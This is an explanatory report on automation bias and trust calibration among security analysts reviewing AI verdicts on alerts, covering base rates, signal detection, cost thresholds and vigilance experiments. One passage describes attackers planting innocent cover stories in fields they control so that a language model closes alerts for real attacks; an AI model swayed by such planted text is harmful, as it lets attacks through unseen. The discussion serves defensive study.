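# Automation bias and trust calibration among security analysts using AI

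## Alert review, AI verdicts and the vocabulary of reliance

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of its work is alert review. An alert is a notice, from a detection tool or a user, that something may be an attack. In the first step, called triage, an analyst decides whether to close the alert as harmless or escalate it for investigation. Most alerts are harmless, because attacks are rare and detection rules are broad enough to flag ordinary activity too.

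An analyst who opens an alert may now find that an AI model has already labeled it malicious or benign, often with a confidence score or a written explanation. That label is the AI verdict. Analysts can make the mistake of accepting a wrong verdict or ignoring a correct one. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Trust calibration means matching an analyst's trust in the AI to its accuracy.

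### One alert, from detection to decision

An alert starts when a tool detects a pattern defined by a rule in network traffic, logins or the activity of a laptop or server, or when a person reports something, usually an employee who has received a suspicious email. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a survey for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Crowley (2026) asked practitioners what triggers a response from their SOC. The most common triggers were alerts from software on laptops and servers (86%), automated alerts from the SIEM (78%) and user reports (77%). The SIEM (security information and event management) system gathers logs from across the organisation and runs detection rules over them. In many SOCs it also holds the alert queue.

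Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC that employs students in its first tier, and they describe the next steps in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*. A first-tier analyst claims an alert from the queue and reads the addresses involved, the times and the type of event. The analyst then looks up the addresses and domains in outside reputation services and internal records, writes down the findings, and either closes the alert as a false positive or escalates it. Escalated alerts go to second-tier analysts, who have wider access to internal systems and know the network better.

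One of that SOC's alerts, from 19 November 2025, shows how much looking-up a single decision can take. A machine had exchanged encrypted traffic with an outside address, and the traffic matched a signature for a backdoor that takes orders from the domain rt-guard.com. Five lookups followed:

1. A search in Splunk, a log tool, retrieved the traffic between the two addresses.
2. VirusTotal, a service that pools the opinions of many security engines, showed that 17 of 95 engines flagged the domain. None of the 95 flagged the numeric address behind it.
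3. Logs in Microsoft Sentinel, a second log tool, linked the outward-facing address in the alert to an internal one.
4. Records of which device held which internal address at what time gave the name of the machine.
5. The staff directory gave its owner.

The conclusion was that an attacker probably controlled the machine, and the recommendation was to isolate it and block the domain. The alert alone was not enough to establish that an attacker was in control. The second lookup could easily have misled someone who checked only the IP address, because the address had a clean record.

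The researchers built an AI agent to run these lookups, which a student analyst otherwise runs by hand, one tool after another. They worked through eight tickets both ways, averaging about 13 minutes by hand and about eight and a half with the agent. The sample is small, and the researchers were timing an agent they had built themselves. The number of tools is typical or even low. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) reports an average of 10.9 consoles per SOC, based on a survey of 300 security professionals by the research firm Omdia.

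### How many alerts arrive, and how many nobody investigates

Current figures for alert volume come mostly from surveys commissioned by security vendors that sell products to reduce the workload, and the surveys disagree widely. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), written for the vendor Prophet Security, reports that the median organisation among 250 respondents receives roughly 100 alerts a day, while the largest organisations raise the mean to nearly 1,000. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) cites a Ponemon Institute survey for the vendor Crogl, which found an average of 4,330 a day for a staff of seven. Techzine reports the vendor Vectra AI's average of 2,992 for 2025, down from 3,832 the year before. Part of the disagreement is probably the gap between a mean and a median. The median of roughly 100 a day better represents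 an ordinary SOC.

Estimates of the share of alerts that nobody investigates range from 28% to 63%. Kohgadai reports an average of 28%, and Omdia's mid-2025 figure for Microsoft is 42%. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) gives 55%, from a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. Ponemon's respondents investigate 37% of alerts, leaving 63% uninvestigated. Vectra also reports 63%, for alerts that remain "unaddressed".

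The interpretation of Ponemon's figures depends heavily on what respondents mean by "investigate". If Ponemon's averages are taken at face value, seven people investigate about 1,600 alerts a day, or about 230 each, which leaves about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour shift. By comparison, an alert took 13 minutes by hand in the university SOC, and the median for a thorough investigation in Kohgadai's survey was about 45 minutes. Either software does most of the investigating or many of the investigations are cursory.

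The popular claim that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts deserves caution. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) attributes it to the 2025 SANS survey, but the survey report, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), contains neither that finding nor any count of alerts.

In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning it put customer data, systems or business at risk. Teams in that position have a motive to let software review the alerts their analysts cannot.

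### Four places where an AI verdict can enter

Most SOCs now use AI. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The remaining 43% of respondents used them outside one, often on an individual analyst's initiative. How AI affects an analyst's judgement depends on when its output arrives in the process.

A model can set the order in which an analyst sees alerts. Microsoft's Defender Queue Assistant gives each incident (a bundle of related alerts) a priority score based on factors including severity, the rarity of the alert type, the attack technique and the importance of the affected machine. The ranking algorithm runs at tens of thousands of customer organisations, so this use of AI is probably very common, although analysts may hardly think of a sort order as a verdict.

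**Advising beside the alert.** The analyst opens an alert and finds the AI's opinion next to it. For example, when Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent judges an alert malicious, it labels it a true positive, attaches an explanation and leaves the incident open for a person. In Kohgadai's survey, 57% of the teams that run AI require a person to review every verdict before closure. That figure does not separate plain advice from the fuller reports some agents write.

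An AI agent can investigate an alert itself and hand the analyst a finished report. Banstola and colleagues' agent delivers a verdict, its reasoning, the evidence and recommended actions, and the analyst approves the draft or sends the agent back with further instructions. The analyst therefore receives evidence that the agent has already selected, whereas an analyst given only a label still has to gather it. Kelly reports that 39% of respondents in the Dropzone survey use AI for autonomous investigations. Microsoft's *The Agentic SOC* reports that, as of February 2026, agents autonomously investigate 75% of incoming incidents for the company's own security team. Neither figure measures how closely people read the results.

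In auto-closing, the AI closes the alerts it judges benign and no person reviews them. Microsoft's triage agent does this too. It marks a false alarm as a false positive, resolves it and records an explanation. As of May 2026, this feature was generally available for emails that users report as phishing or malware, and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts. The same product can therefore advise on the alerts it calls malicious and close the rest itself.

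Auto-closing is harder to count than the other uses, but Kohgadai's numbers put a rough ceiling on it of about 17% of organisations. Some 40% of respondents run AI, and 43% of those do not require human review of every verdict. The real share is likely lower, since a team without such a rule may still review nearly everything. Woollacott (2026), in *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*, reports a looser but consistent figure from the vendor ExtraHop. It found that 68% of detections still need a person to resolve them, and older scripted automation presumably accounts for part of the remainder.

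### Trust, reliance and their errors

In another Omdia survey, which Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) summarises, 41% of 500 security professionals were concerned about over-reliance on AI. Crowley describes the danger in terms of trust, arguing that the biggest AI risk in a SOC is the analyst who trusts a bad tool. The research distinguishes between trust and reliance.

Trust is an attitude: the analyst expects the AI to help when the answer is uncertain and a mistake would have consequences. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's verdict. Either can occur without the other. An analyst with little faith in the AI may still accept its verdicts at the end of a shift with sixty alerts left, and one who trusts it completely may re-check every alert because the manager requires it. Researchers can therefore measure trust with a questionnaire, but they need a record of the analyst's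 decisions to identify reliance.

Over-reliance is accepting AI verdicts that are wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring verdicts that are right. Calibrated reliance means depending on the AI to the degree, and in the cases, that its accuracy justifies. If an AI is excellent on phishing emails and poor on cloud alerts, an analyst who accepts 90% of its verdicts on each may have an acceptance rate that matches the AI's average accuracy, yet still trust it too little on phishing emails and too much on cloud alerts.

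Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. A complacent analyst stops monitoring the AI, perhaps by no longer opening the logs behind its reports. Automation bias, by contrast, concerns a particular decision, in which the analyst relies on the AI's recommendation instead of their own evidence. The two often occur together.

Two kinds of error can result. A commission error is acting on a wrong AI verdict. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automation did not point to it. These names can be confusing in a SOC, where the most damaging action is often closing an alert. An analyst who closes an alert about a real attack because the AI called it benign has made a commission error, even though the attack is missed. An analyst makes an omission error if the AI's report covers one infected laptop but leaves out a second, and the analyst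 never looks for it.

Most of this vocabulary comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), distinguished misuse, or over-reliance on automation, from disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s while studying pilots and their decision aids, and divided the resulting errors into errors of omission and commission. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), treated trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it, and argued that designers should aim for trust that matches what the automation can do.

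For a single verdict there are four possible outcomes:

| | Analyst accepts the verdict | Analyst rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | **Appropriate reliance.** The AI calls the traffic to rt-guard.com malicious. The analyst escalates. | **Under-reliance.** The AI calls a new mailbox rule that forwards invoices to an outside address malicious. The analyst has seen a dozen harmless rules that week and closes the alert. |
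| **AI is wrong** | **Over-reliance.** The AI calls a login with a stolen password benign because it comes through a familiar VPN service. The analyst closes the alert. | **Appropriate rejection.** The AI calls a web request an attack on a database. The analyst checks the traffic and finds a request for an image. |

The invoice and VPN cases are invented, but the image request comes from a real alert described by Banstola and colleagues. The alert was for a possible SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a web request. Their agent took the signature match and some VirusTotal detections as strong evidence, called the alert malicious and recommended isolating the web server. The analyst told it to look at the traffic itself, which showed a request for an image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", and that text had triggered the rule. The agent then changed its verdict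 to a likely false positive, a correction that depended on the analyst knowing which evidence to ask for.

The table records outcomes, which are weak evidence of how the analyst reached them. Rubber-stamping means approving AI verdicts without a check that could have overturned them. If the AI is right 95 times in 100, an analyst who rubber-stamps everything lands in the top-left cell 95 times and on most days looks the same as a careful one. An analyst can also check properly and still accept a wrong verdict, if an attacker has planted evidence good enough to fool both the AI and the analyst. That acceptance counts as over-reliance, even though automation bias didn't cause it.

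Some failures occur without an analyst accepting or rejecting an AI verdict. If a model ranks a real attack near the bottom of the queue and nobody scrolls that far, the result is an omission error. When alerts are closed automatically, analysts don't decide on individual alerts either. The team decided to rely on the AI earlier, when someone turned on auto-closing for a whole class of alerts.

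## What base rates and error costs imply for reviewing alerts

How much an analyst should believe an alert, or an AI verdict about it, depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Basic probability shows that most of a good detector's alarms can be false, and that a careful analyst can be right to let some attacks through.

### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

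The standard demonstration is in Axelsson's 2000 article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. It uses a hypothetical small site with about two dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) each day. Two intrusions happen per day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the million records, or 2 in 100,000, belong to an attack.

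A detector examines every record. Its recall is the share of attack records that set off an alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless records that do. The person who has to respond cares about precision, the probability that an alarm is real, which Bayes' rule gives:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Suppose the detector has perfect recall and a false positive rate of only 1 in 100,000:

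0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 records, 20 of which come from attacks. If it flags all 20, along with 1 in 100,000 of the harmless records, it raises about 30 alarms, and its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is about 67%. If it catches a more realistic 70% of the attack records, precision falls to 58%. If it catches all of them but flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited mainly by its false alarms.

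The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for every person who has the disease.

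The way people in SOCs talk about alerts makes the fallacy easier to commit. When analysts complain of "99% false positives", they mean that 99% of alerts are harmless, which is a precision of 1%. The false positive rate may still be tiny. In Axelsson's example, a rate of 0.1% makes 98% of alarms false.

Attacks are rare, which makes a detector's alarms unreliable. It also means that more than 99.99% of the records that raise no alarm are harmless, even if the detector misses every attack. So when an AI is right about nearly every alert it calls benign, that is almost no evidence that it can recognise an attack.

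Axelsson expected the problem to persist, since computers would produce more logs every year and the number of attacks would probably not grow as fast. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested current methods in a simulated environment modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Rules that match single events against known-bad patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%. Methods that add up weak signals about the same person or machine did much better, and the best found 65% of attacks with no more than one false alarm a day. But when the simulated fleet grew tenfold, the share of attacks found within a fixed limit of ten false alarms a day halved. The simulation logs everything perfectly, so these results are probably best cases.

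### False alarms and benign triggers

Axelsson's prevalence is for raw log records. An analyst's queue holds only what some rule has already picked out, so attacks should be more common there. They can still be extremely rare. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, sorted 14.4 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre, raised between December 2020 and July 2022:

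| Reason for the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The top row represents 1,114 alerts, or about 1 in 13,000. These came from three attacks, and a single compromised database server accounted for 1,101 of the alerts. Prevalence therefore depends on whether one counts alerts or incidents. It depends even more on what counts as an attack. If a SOC also wants its analysts to escalate failed attempts, prevalence rises from 0.01% to at least 27%. The centre's network is unusually open, and the data exclude alerts from software on individual machines, so the exact shares will differ elsewhere.

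A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule's condition, but for activity that the organisation knows about and accepts. A false alarm, strictly speaking, occurs when the tool mistakes harmless activity for a security event. At the supercomputing centre, the largest group of benign triggers came from security firms that the centre had hired to probe its own network. The term "benign trigger" comes from an analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of SOC practitioners. Another interviewee described a flood of accurate alerts about outdated versions of Java, which many of the companies ran anyway.

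Some cases are hard to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off an SQL injection alert because "drop table" is also a database command. The rule matched the text it was written to match, but nobody had sent a command to a database.

A better-written rule can remove a false alarm, but recognising a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organisation, such as which scanner belongs to whom. Yang and colleagues needed two of the SOC's own analysts to go through the alert categories with them, and still could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts. An AI model without that local knowledge will tend to call benign triggers malicious.

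Practitioners disagree about how much false positives matter. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. But in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), 15 of the 18 analysts and managers interviewed said false positives were not a major issue for their SOC. Both samples are small, and the two findings are compatible if false positives are frequent but manageable. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the findings also differ because much of what people call false positives is benign triggers, for which analysts don't blame the tool.

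Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees manage false positives by tuning, which means adjusting or suppressing rules that fire too often. One manager said he could eliminate every false positive, "but I am going to miss some of the true positives."

### Skill and readiness to raise an alarm

Signal detection theory describes that manager's trade-off precisely, for both people and detectors. It assumes that a reviewer reduces everything about an alert to one number, the strength of the evidence that it is an attack. In the basic theory, the values for harmless alerts form a bell curve, and the values for attacks form a second bell curve, shifted towards stronger evidence. The curves overlap because some attacks look ordinary and some ordinary activity looks alarming.

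Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the reviewer is guessing. The criterion is the point on the evidence scale above which the reviewer escalates. A reviewer who lowers it catches more attacks but also escalates more harmless alerts. Only better evidence or better judgement raises d′. Benign triggers probably lower d′ for a reviewer who lacks local knowledge, because they produce the same evidence as attacks.

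The ideal criterion depends on prevalence and costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, express it as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the alert were an attack than if it were harmless. If correct decisions cost nothing, the reviewer should escalate when the likelihood ratio is at least

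β = (P(benign) / P(attack)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Take a reviewer with d′ = 2 and a queue of 10,000 alerts, of which 1% are attacks. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, β is 99 × 1/10, or 9.9. With the centre of the harmless curve at zero, the criterion sits at d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, which is about 2.15. Only 44% of the attack curve lies above that point, along with 1.6% of the harmless curve. The ideal reviewer therefore misses more than half of the attacks. The same calculation for other costs gives:

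| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 9,900 | Precision of escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 44 | 158 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 84 | 1,583 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 98 | 5,565 | 1.7% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row (d′ = 2). Recall ranges from 10% to 98% only because the criterion changes, so recall alone is a poor measure of an analyst's ability. Researchers who know both recall and the false positive rate can calculate d′ by converting each to its position on the standard bell curve and subtracting the second from the first.

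It may seem perverse that missing 56 attacks in 100 could be ideal. But a reviewer who insisted on catching 84 would escalate about 1,400 more harmless alerts, and at ten to one the 40 extra attacks are worth only 400 of them. Anyone who finds this unacceptable probably believes that a miss costs far more than ten false alarms. At a thousand to one, though, the ideal reviewer catches 98% of attacks and escalates 56% of everything harmless. (How far real people move their criterion when attacks are rare is an empirical question, taken up in the next section.)

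### The same rule as a probability

An AI tool usually gives a probability rather than a likelihood ratio, so it helps to restate the rule. Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack, after taking all the evidence into account. Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and C_FN for the cost of a miss. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

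p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this threshold and notes that the best decision can be to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may rightly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the threshold to alerts. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, and an analyst who closes every alert below 50% acts as though the two errors were equally bad. Their evaluation used simulated analysts who follow fixed rules, so it supports the arithmetic but provides no evidence about people.

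This threshold and β describe the same decision. Prevalence appears in β but not in the probability threshold, because it has already gone into p. The calculation goes wrong if p was worked out for a different prevalence. Suppose a model learned from data that were half attacks, and gives an alert 90%. That is odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an attack. In a queue with 1% attacks the starting odds are 99 times lower, so the odds become 9 to 99 and the probability about 8%. At a cost ratio of ten to one, the analyst should close an alert that the model scored at 90%. (Elkan's correction assumes that attacks and harmless alerts each look the same in both settings. What analysts make of such scores on a screen is a separate matter.)

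Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost ratio, and a single figure may not exist. An attack that sets off many alerts gives a SOC many chances to catch it, so missing one of the 1,101 alerts from the compromised database server may not have mattered. The cost of a false alarm also varies, because time spent on it is time not spent on other alerts. The bottom row of the table requires 5,663 investigations, which would take more than 4,200 hours at 45 minutes each, the median that respondents in Kohgadai's survey gave for a thorough investigation. A team that can investigate only about 200 of the 10,000 alerts ends up in the ten-to-one row, whatever it believes about the cost of a breach. Limited capacity is a good reason to judge detectors as Canale does, by recall within a fixed number of false alarms.

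Besides closing or escalating an alert, an analyst can wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long to wait before acting on an alert, since acting on every one is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

### Adding an AI verdict

Now let an AI label the same 10,000 alerts before the analyst sees them. Its recall is 90%, and it wrongly calls 5% of harmless alerts malicious. The queue splits into two piles:

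| AI verdict | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Total | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15.4% |
| Benign | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 | 0.1% |

A malicious verdict is wrong about 85% of the time, but it is still very informative because it raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 15%. A benign verdict lowers that probability from 1% to about 0.11%.

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth escalating when the probability of an attack exceeds a threshold of 9.1%. An analyst with no evidence except the AI's verdict should then escalate every alert it labels malicious and close every alert it labels benign, so complete deference is rational. Deferring to benign verdicts stops being rational once a miss is more than about 940 times as bad as a false alarm, because the threshold then falls below the share of attacks among the alerts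 labeled benign.

Analysts who have their own evidence should combine it with the AI's verdict. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the simplest way to do this, which is to keep the formula for β but replace the overall prevalence with the share of attacks among alerts that received the same verdict. This produces one criterion for each verdict. At a cost ratio of ten to one, β falls from 9.9 to 0.55 for alerts that the AI calls malicious, so weak evidence is enough to escalate. For alerts that the AI calls benign, β rises to 94, so the analyst should overrule the AI only on evidence that is at least 94 times as probable under an attack as under benign activity.

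With d′ = 2, an analyst who follows both criteria does far better than either party alone, provided that the analyst's errors and the AI's are unrelated:

| Who decides | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless alerts escalated | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 44 | 158 | about 720 |
| AI alone | 90 | 495 | about 600 |
| Analyst using both criteria | 82 | 125 | about 300 |

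Most of the gain comes from the 585 alerts the AI labels malicious. The analyst closes about 380 of them, including 9 real attacks. Among the 9,415 alerts the AI labels benign, the analyst overrules the AI about 6 times, catching one attack and missing nine.

Even an ideal analyst can therefore appear to show automation bias. This analyst accepts more than 99.9% of benign verdicts, including nine of the ten that are wrong. Each of those nine is a commission error and an instance of over-reliance, yet no change of criterion would reduce the total cost of errors. The same analyst rejects about two-thirds of malicious verdicts. A manager who looked only at acceptance rates might suspect the analyst of rubber-stamping the AI's benign verdicts and distrusting its malicious ones.

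The theory also ignores the time it takes to review evidence. At the 13 minutes per alert that Banstola and colleagues measured for manual triage, reviewing the alerts the AI labeled benign would take about 2,000 hours and recover one attack. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, it is rational to leave most of those alerts unreviewed. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the analyst should overrule the AI much more readily, and would then catch 8 or 9 of the 10 attacks it missed. The AI's verdicts still save work at that ratio, because harmless escalations drop from 5,565 to around 2,000 while total recall stays at about 98%.

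How much an analyst should defer to the aid also depends on the analyst's skill. Meyer and Kuchar show that the ideal ratio between the two values of β depends only on the quality of the aid, so here it is 171 for every analyst. But at ten to one, overruling a benign verdict requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 94, which a novice rarely has. An analyst with d′ = 1 should therefore practically never overrule a benign verdict, whereas one with d′ = 3 would correctly overrule the verdict for about half of the attacks the aid labels benign.

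Combining two judges' assessments often improves accuracy less than one might expect. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an aid with d′ = 1 each can reach a combined d′ of at most about 1.3. If the aid has d′ = 2 and the person has 1, the best possible d′ is 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. Giving either assessment the wrong weight can easily cancel such small gains. A person can do worse than they would alone if they trust a weak aid too much, or worse than the aid would alone if they trust a strong one too little.

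The example may also overstate the AI's accuracy. In Canale's tests, a language model closed 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks. (The comparison is rough because Canale counts false alarms by alert and attacks by case.) At those rates, a benign verdict divides the odds of an attack by only two or three, compared with 9.5 in the example. With the same 10,000 alerts, the analyst should start reviewing those marked benign once a missed attack is somewhere between 200 and 290 times as bad as a false alarm.

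### When the analyst and the AI share their errors

Every combined figure above is correct only if the analyst's evidence and the AI's verdict are independent, both among real attacks and among false alarms. For real attacks, this means the analyst is no more likely to miss an attack when the AI has missed it. This independence often doesn't hold in a SOC.

The most obvious violation is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the AI calls an alert malicious because a reputation service lists the address. The analyst opens the same service, sees the same listing and takes it as confirmation. Multiplying the odds by 18 for the verdict and again for the listing gives a probability of 77%. The correct probability is still 15%, because the verdict already reflects the listing. Counting a clean record twice is more dangerous, because it makes the chance of an attack look like 1 in 9,000 when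 it is 1 in 940.

This could have happened with the rt-guard.com alert, where the numeric address had a clean record. If an AI had looked up only that address and an analyst had repeated the lookup, both would have reached the same wrong conclusion.

The analyst and the AI can miss the same attacks even when they use different evidence, because some attacks are harder to see. The ten attacks that the AI missed are therefore probably not typical. Suppose they look only half as unusual to the analyst as attacks in general, so that their curve is one standard deviation from the harmless curve instead of two. At a thousand to one, the analyst then catches about 5 of the 10, compared with 8 or 9 if their errors were independent. This would not be noticeable in the analyst's overall record, because these ten attacks are a small part of it.

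Attackers can deliberately cause errors that the AI and the analyst share. Canale found that cover stories (innocent explanations planted in fields the attacker controls) led the language model to close more alerts for real attacks. An analyst who reads the same field may believe the same story. The AI's average recall is therefore the wrong estimate of how well it detects attacks by someone who has prepared for it.

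Some evidence from medicine suggests that experts can overlook this overlap. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Judged against the pooled opinion of five senior specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Their answers best fitted a model in which they gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image.

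Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who merely gives the AI too little weight still gains from seeing its prediction, but someone who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can make worse decisions on some cases than they would without the AI. The patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did help the radiologists. For a security analyst, the nearest equivalents are probably calling the employee whose login looks odd, or knowing that another team started a scan that morning. Such information is more useful than repeating the AI's lookups because it can reveal errors that the AI's own evidence cannot.

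## Missed attacks when most alerts are benign

In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, the ideal reviewer missed 56 of the 100 attacks because catching more would have meant too many false alarms. People also miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare, but they may miss more than the ideal reviewer would, and they get tired.

Psychologists treat these failures as two separate effects. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the vigilance decrement, they miss a larger share the longer they keep watch. An analyst could show the low-prevalence effect in the first minute of a shift, and the vigilance decrement even in a queue full of attacks.

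The vigilance decrement became known during the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they stayed on watch. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review of vigilance research, reports that the decline was greatest for brief, rare or faint signals. Norman Mackworth reproduced the effect in 1948 by having people watch a clock hand for occasional irregular movements. Radiologists were the first to worry about low prevalence, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested its effect in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. Cutting the share of bags that held a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016).

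*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that the signal in vigilance experiments soon disappears, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An alert also stays in the queue until someone closes it, so triage is closer to reading mammograms than to watching radar. The vigilance decrement probably matters more for analysts who watch a live dashboard.

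### Experiments with simulated attacks

The security experiment closest to radar watching is by Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*. They recruited 24 people at and around a US Air Force base to watch a scrolling display of network addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. An attack was a new address and port that exactly matched a pair still visible lower in the same column. The display updated 8 or 16 times a minute, an attack appeared in 5% or 20% of updates, and participants had three seconds to press a key. Six people worked under each of the four combinations:

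| Updates a minute | Share that were attacks | Recall, first 30 minutes | Recall, last 10 minutes | Attacks per person, last 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 93% | 75% | 4 |
| 8 | 20% | 92% | 80% | 16 |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 44% | 8 |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% | 32 |

Pace had the largest effect on recall, which averaged 89% on the slow display and 66% on the fast one over the whole watch. The prevalence of attacks made almost no difference at the slow pace, but at the fast pace people caught 77% of attacks when they were common and 56% when they were rare.

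Recall held steady for half an hour and then dropped, so Sawyer and colleagues suggest 30-minute shifts. The drop was statistically significant, but it was based on few attacks. In the slow, 5% group, six people together missed five more attacks in the fourth ten-minute period than in the third. The task also required no judgement about what an attack looks like, since a simple program could have found every match.

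Later work gives less reason to expect performance to decline during a session. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, gave 25 volunteers, whom they describe as network defence analysts, two one-hour sessions on a simulated console spread over three monitors. In the session where the task was as hard as possible throughout, 24 of the 25 improved over the hour, while in the session where it became steadily harder, 24 of the 25 got worse. Guidetti and colleagues interpret the worsening as a vigilance decrement, but people could have done worse without tiring because the task was getting harder. The session with constant difficulty is the better test, and practice seems to have outweighed fatigue there.

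Email experiments vary prevalence more widely. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence. On such a curve, going from 2% to 1% lowers accuracy as much as going from 20% to 10%. However, many different curves fit three points, so this one is not a reliable guide to a queue where 1 alert in 13,000 is an attack. The sample was also small, at 33 students according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). Each person in the 1% condition received only three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the main result depends on about 33 emails.

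In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the effect but did not find it. The study used real emails, and more of them than the original, at phishing prevalences of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The groups did not differ significantly in misses, criterion or discriminability.

Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, ran three experiments in which people classified emails as legitimate or not. In one, participants were worse at telling phishing from legitimate emails when phishing was rare. In another, a heavier email load made people less accurate when half the emails were phishing. Participants detected phishing at close to chance levels in all three experiments, yet they were overconfident and rated the task as easy.

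*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) comes closest to actual triage. Its 52 participants, mostly from a university, played junior analysts deciding whether to escalate "impossible travel" alarms, in which one user logs in from two cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. Each alarm listed the cities, the login counts, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN. A playbook gave typical travel times and advice. Participants worked at their own pace and got no feedback.

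One group saw 25 attacks and 25 false alarms. The other saw 7 attacks and 43 false alarms, so 86% of its alarms were false. (The "false alarm rate" in the title is this share, not the false positive rate.) The results were:

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median recall | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean recall | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Median time for all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

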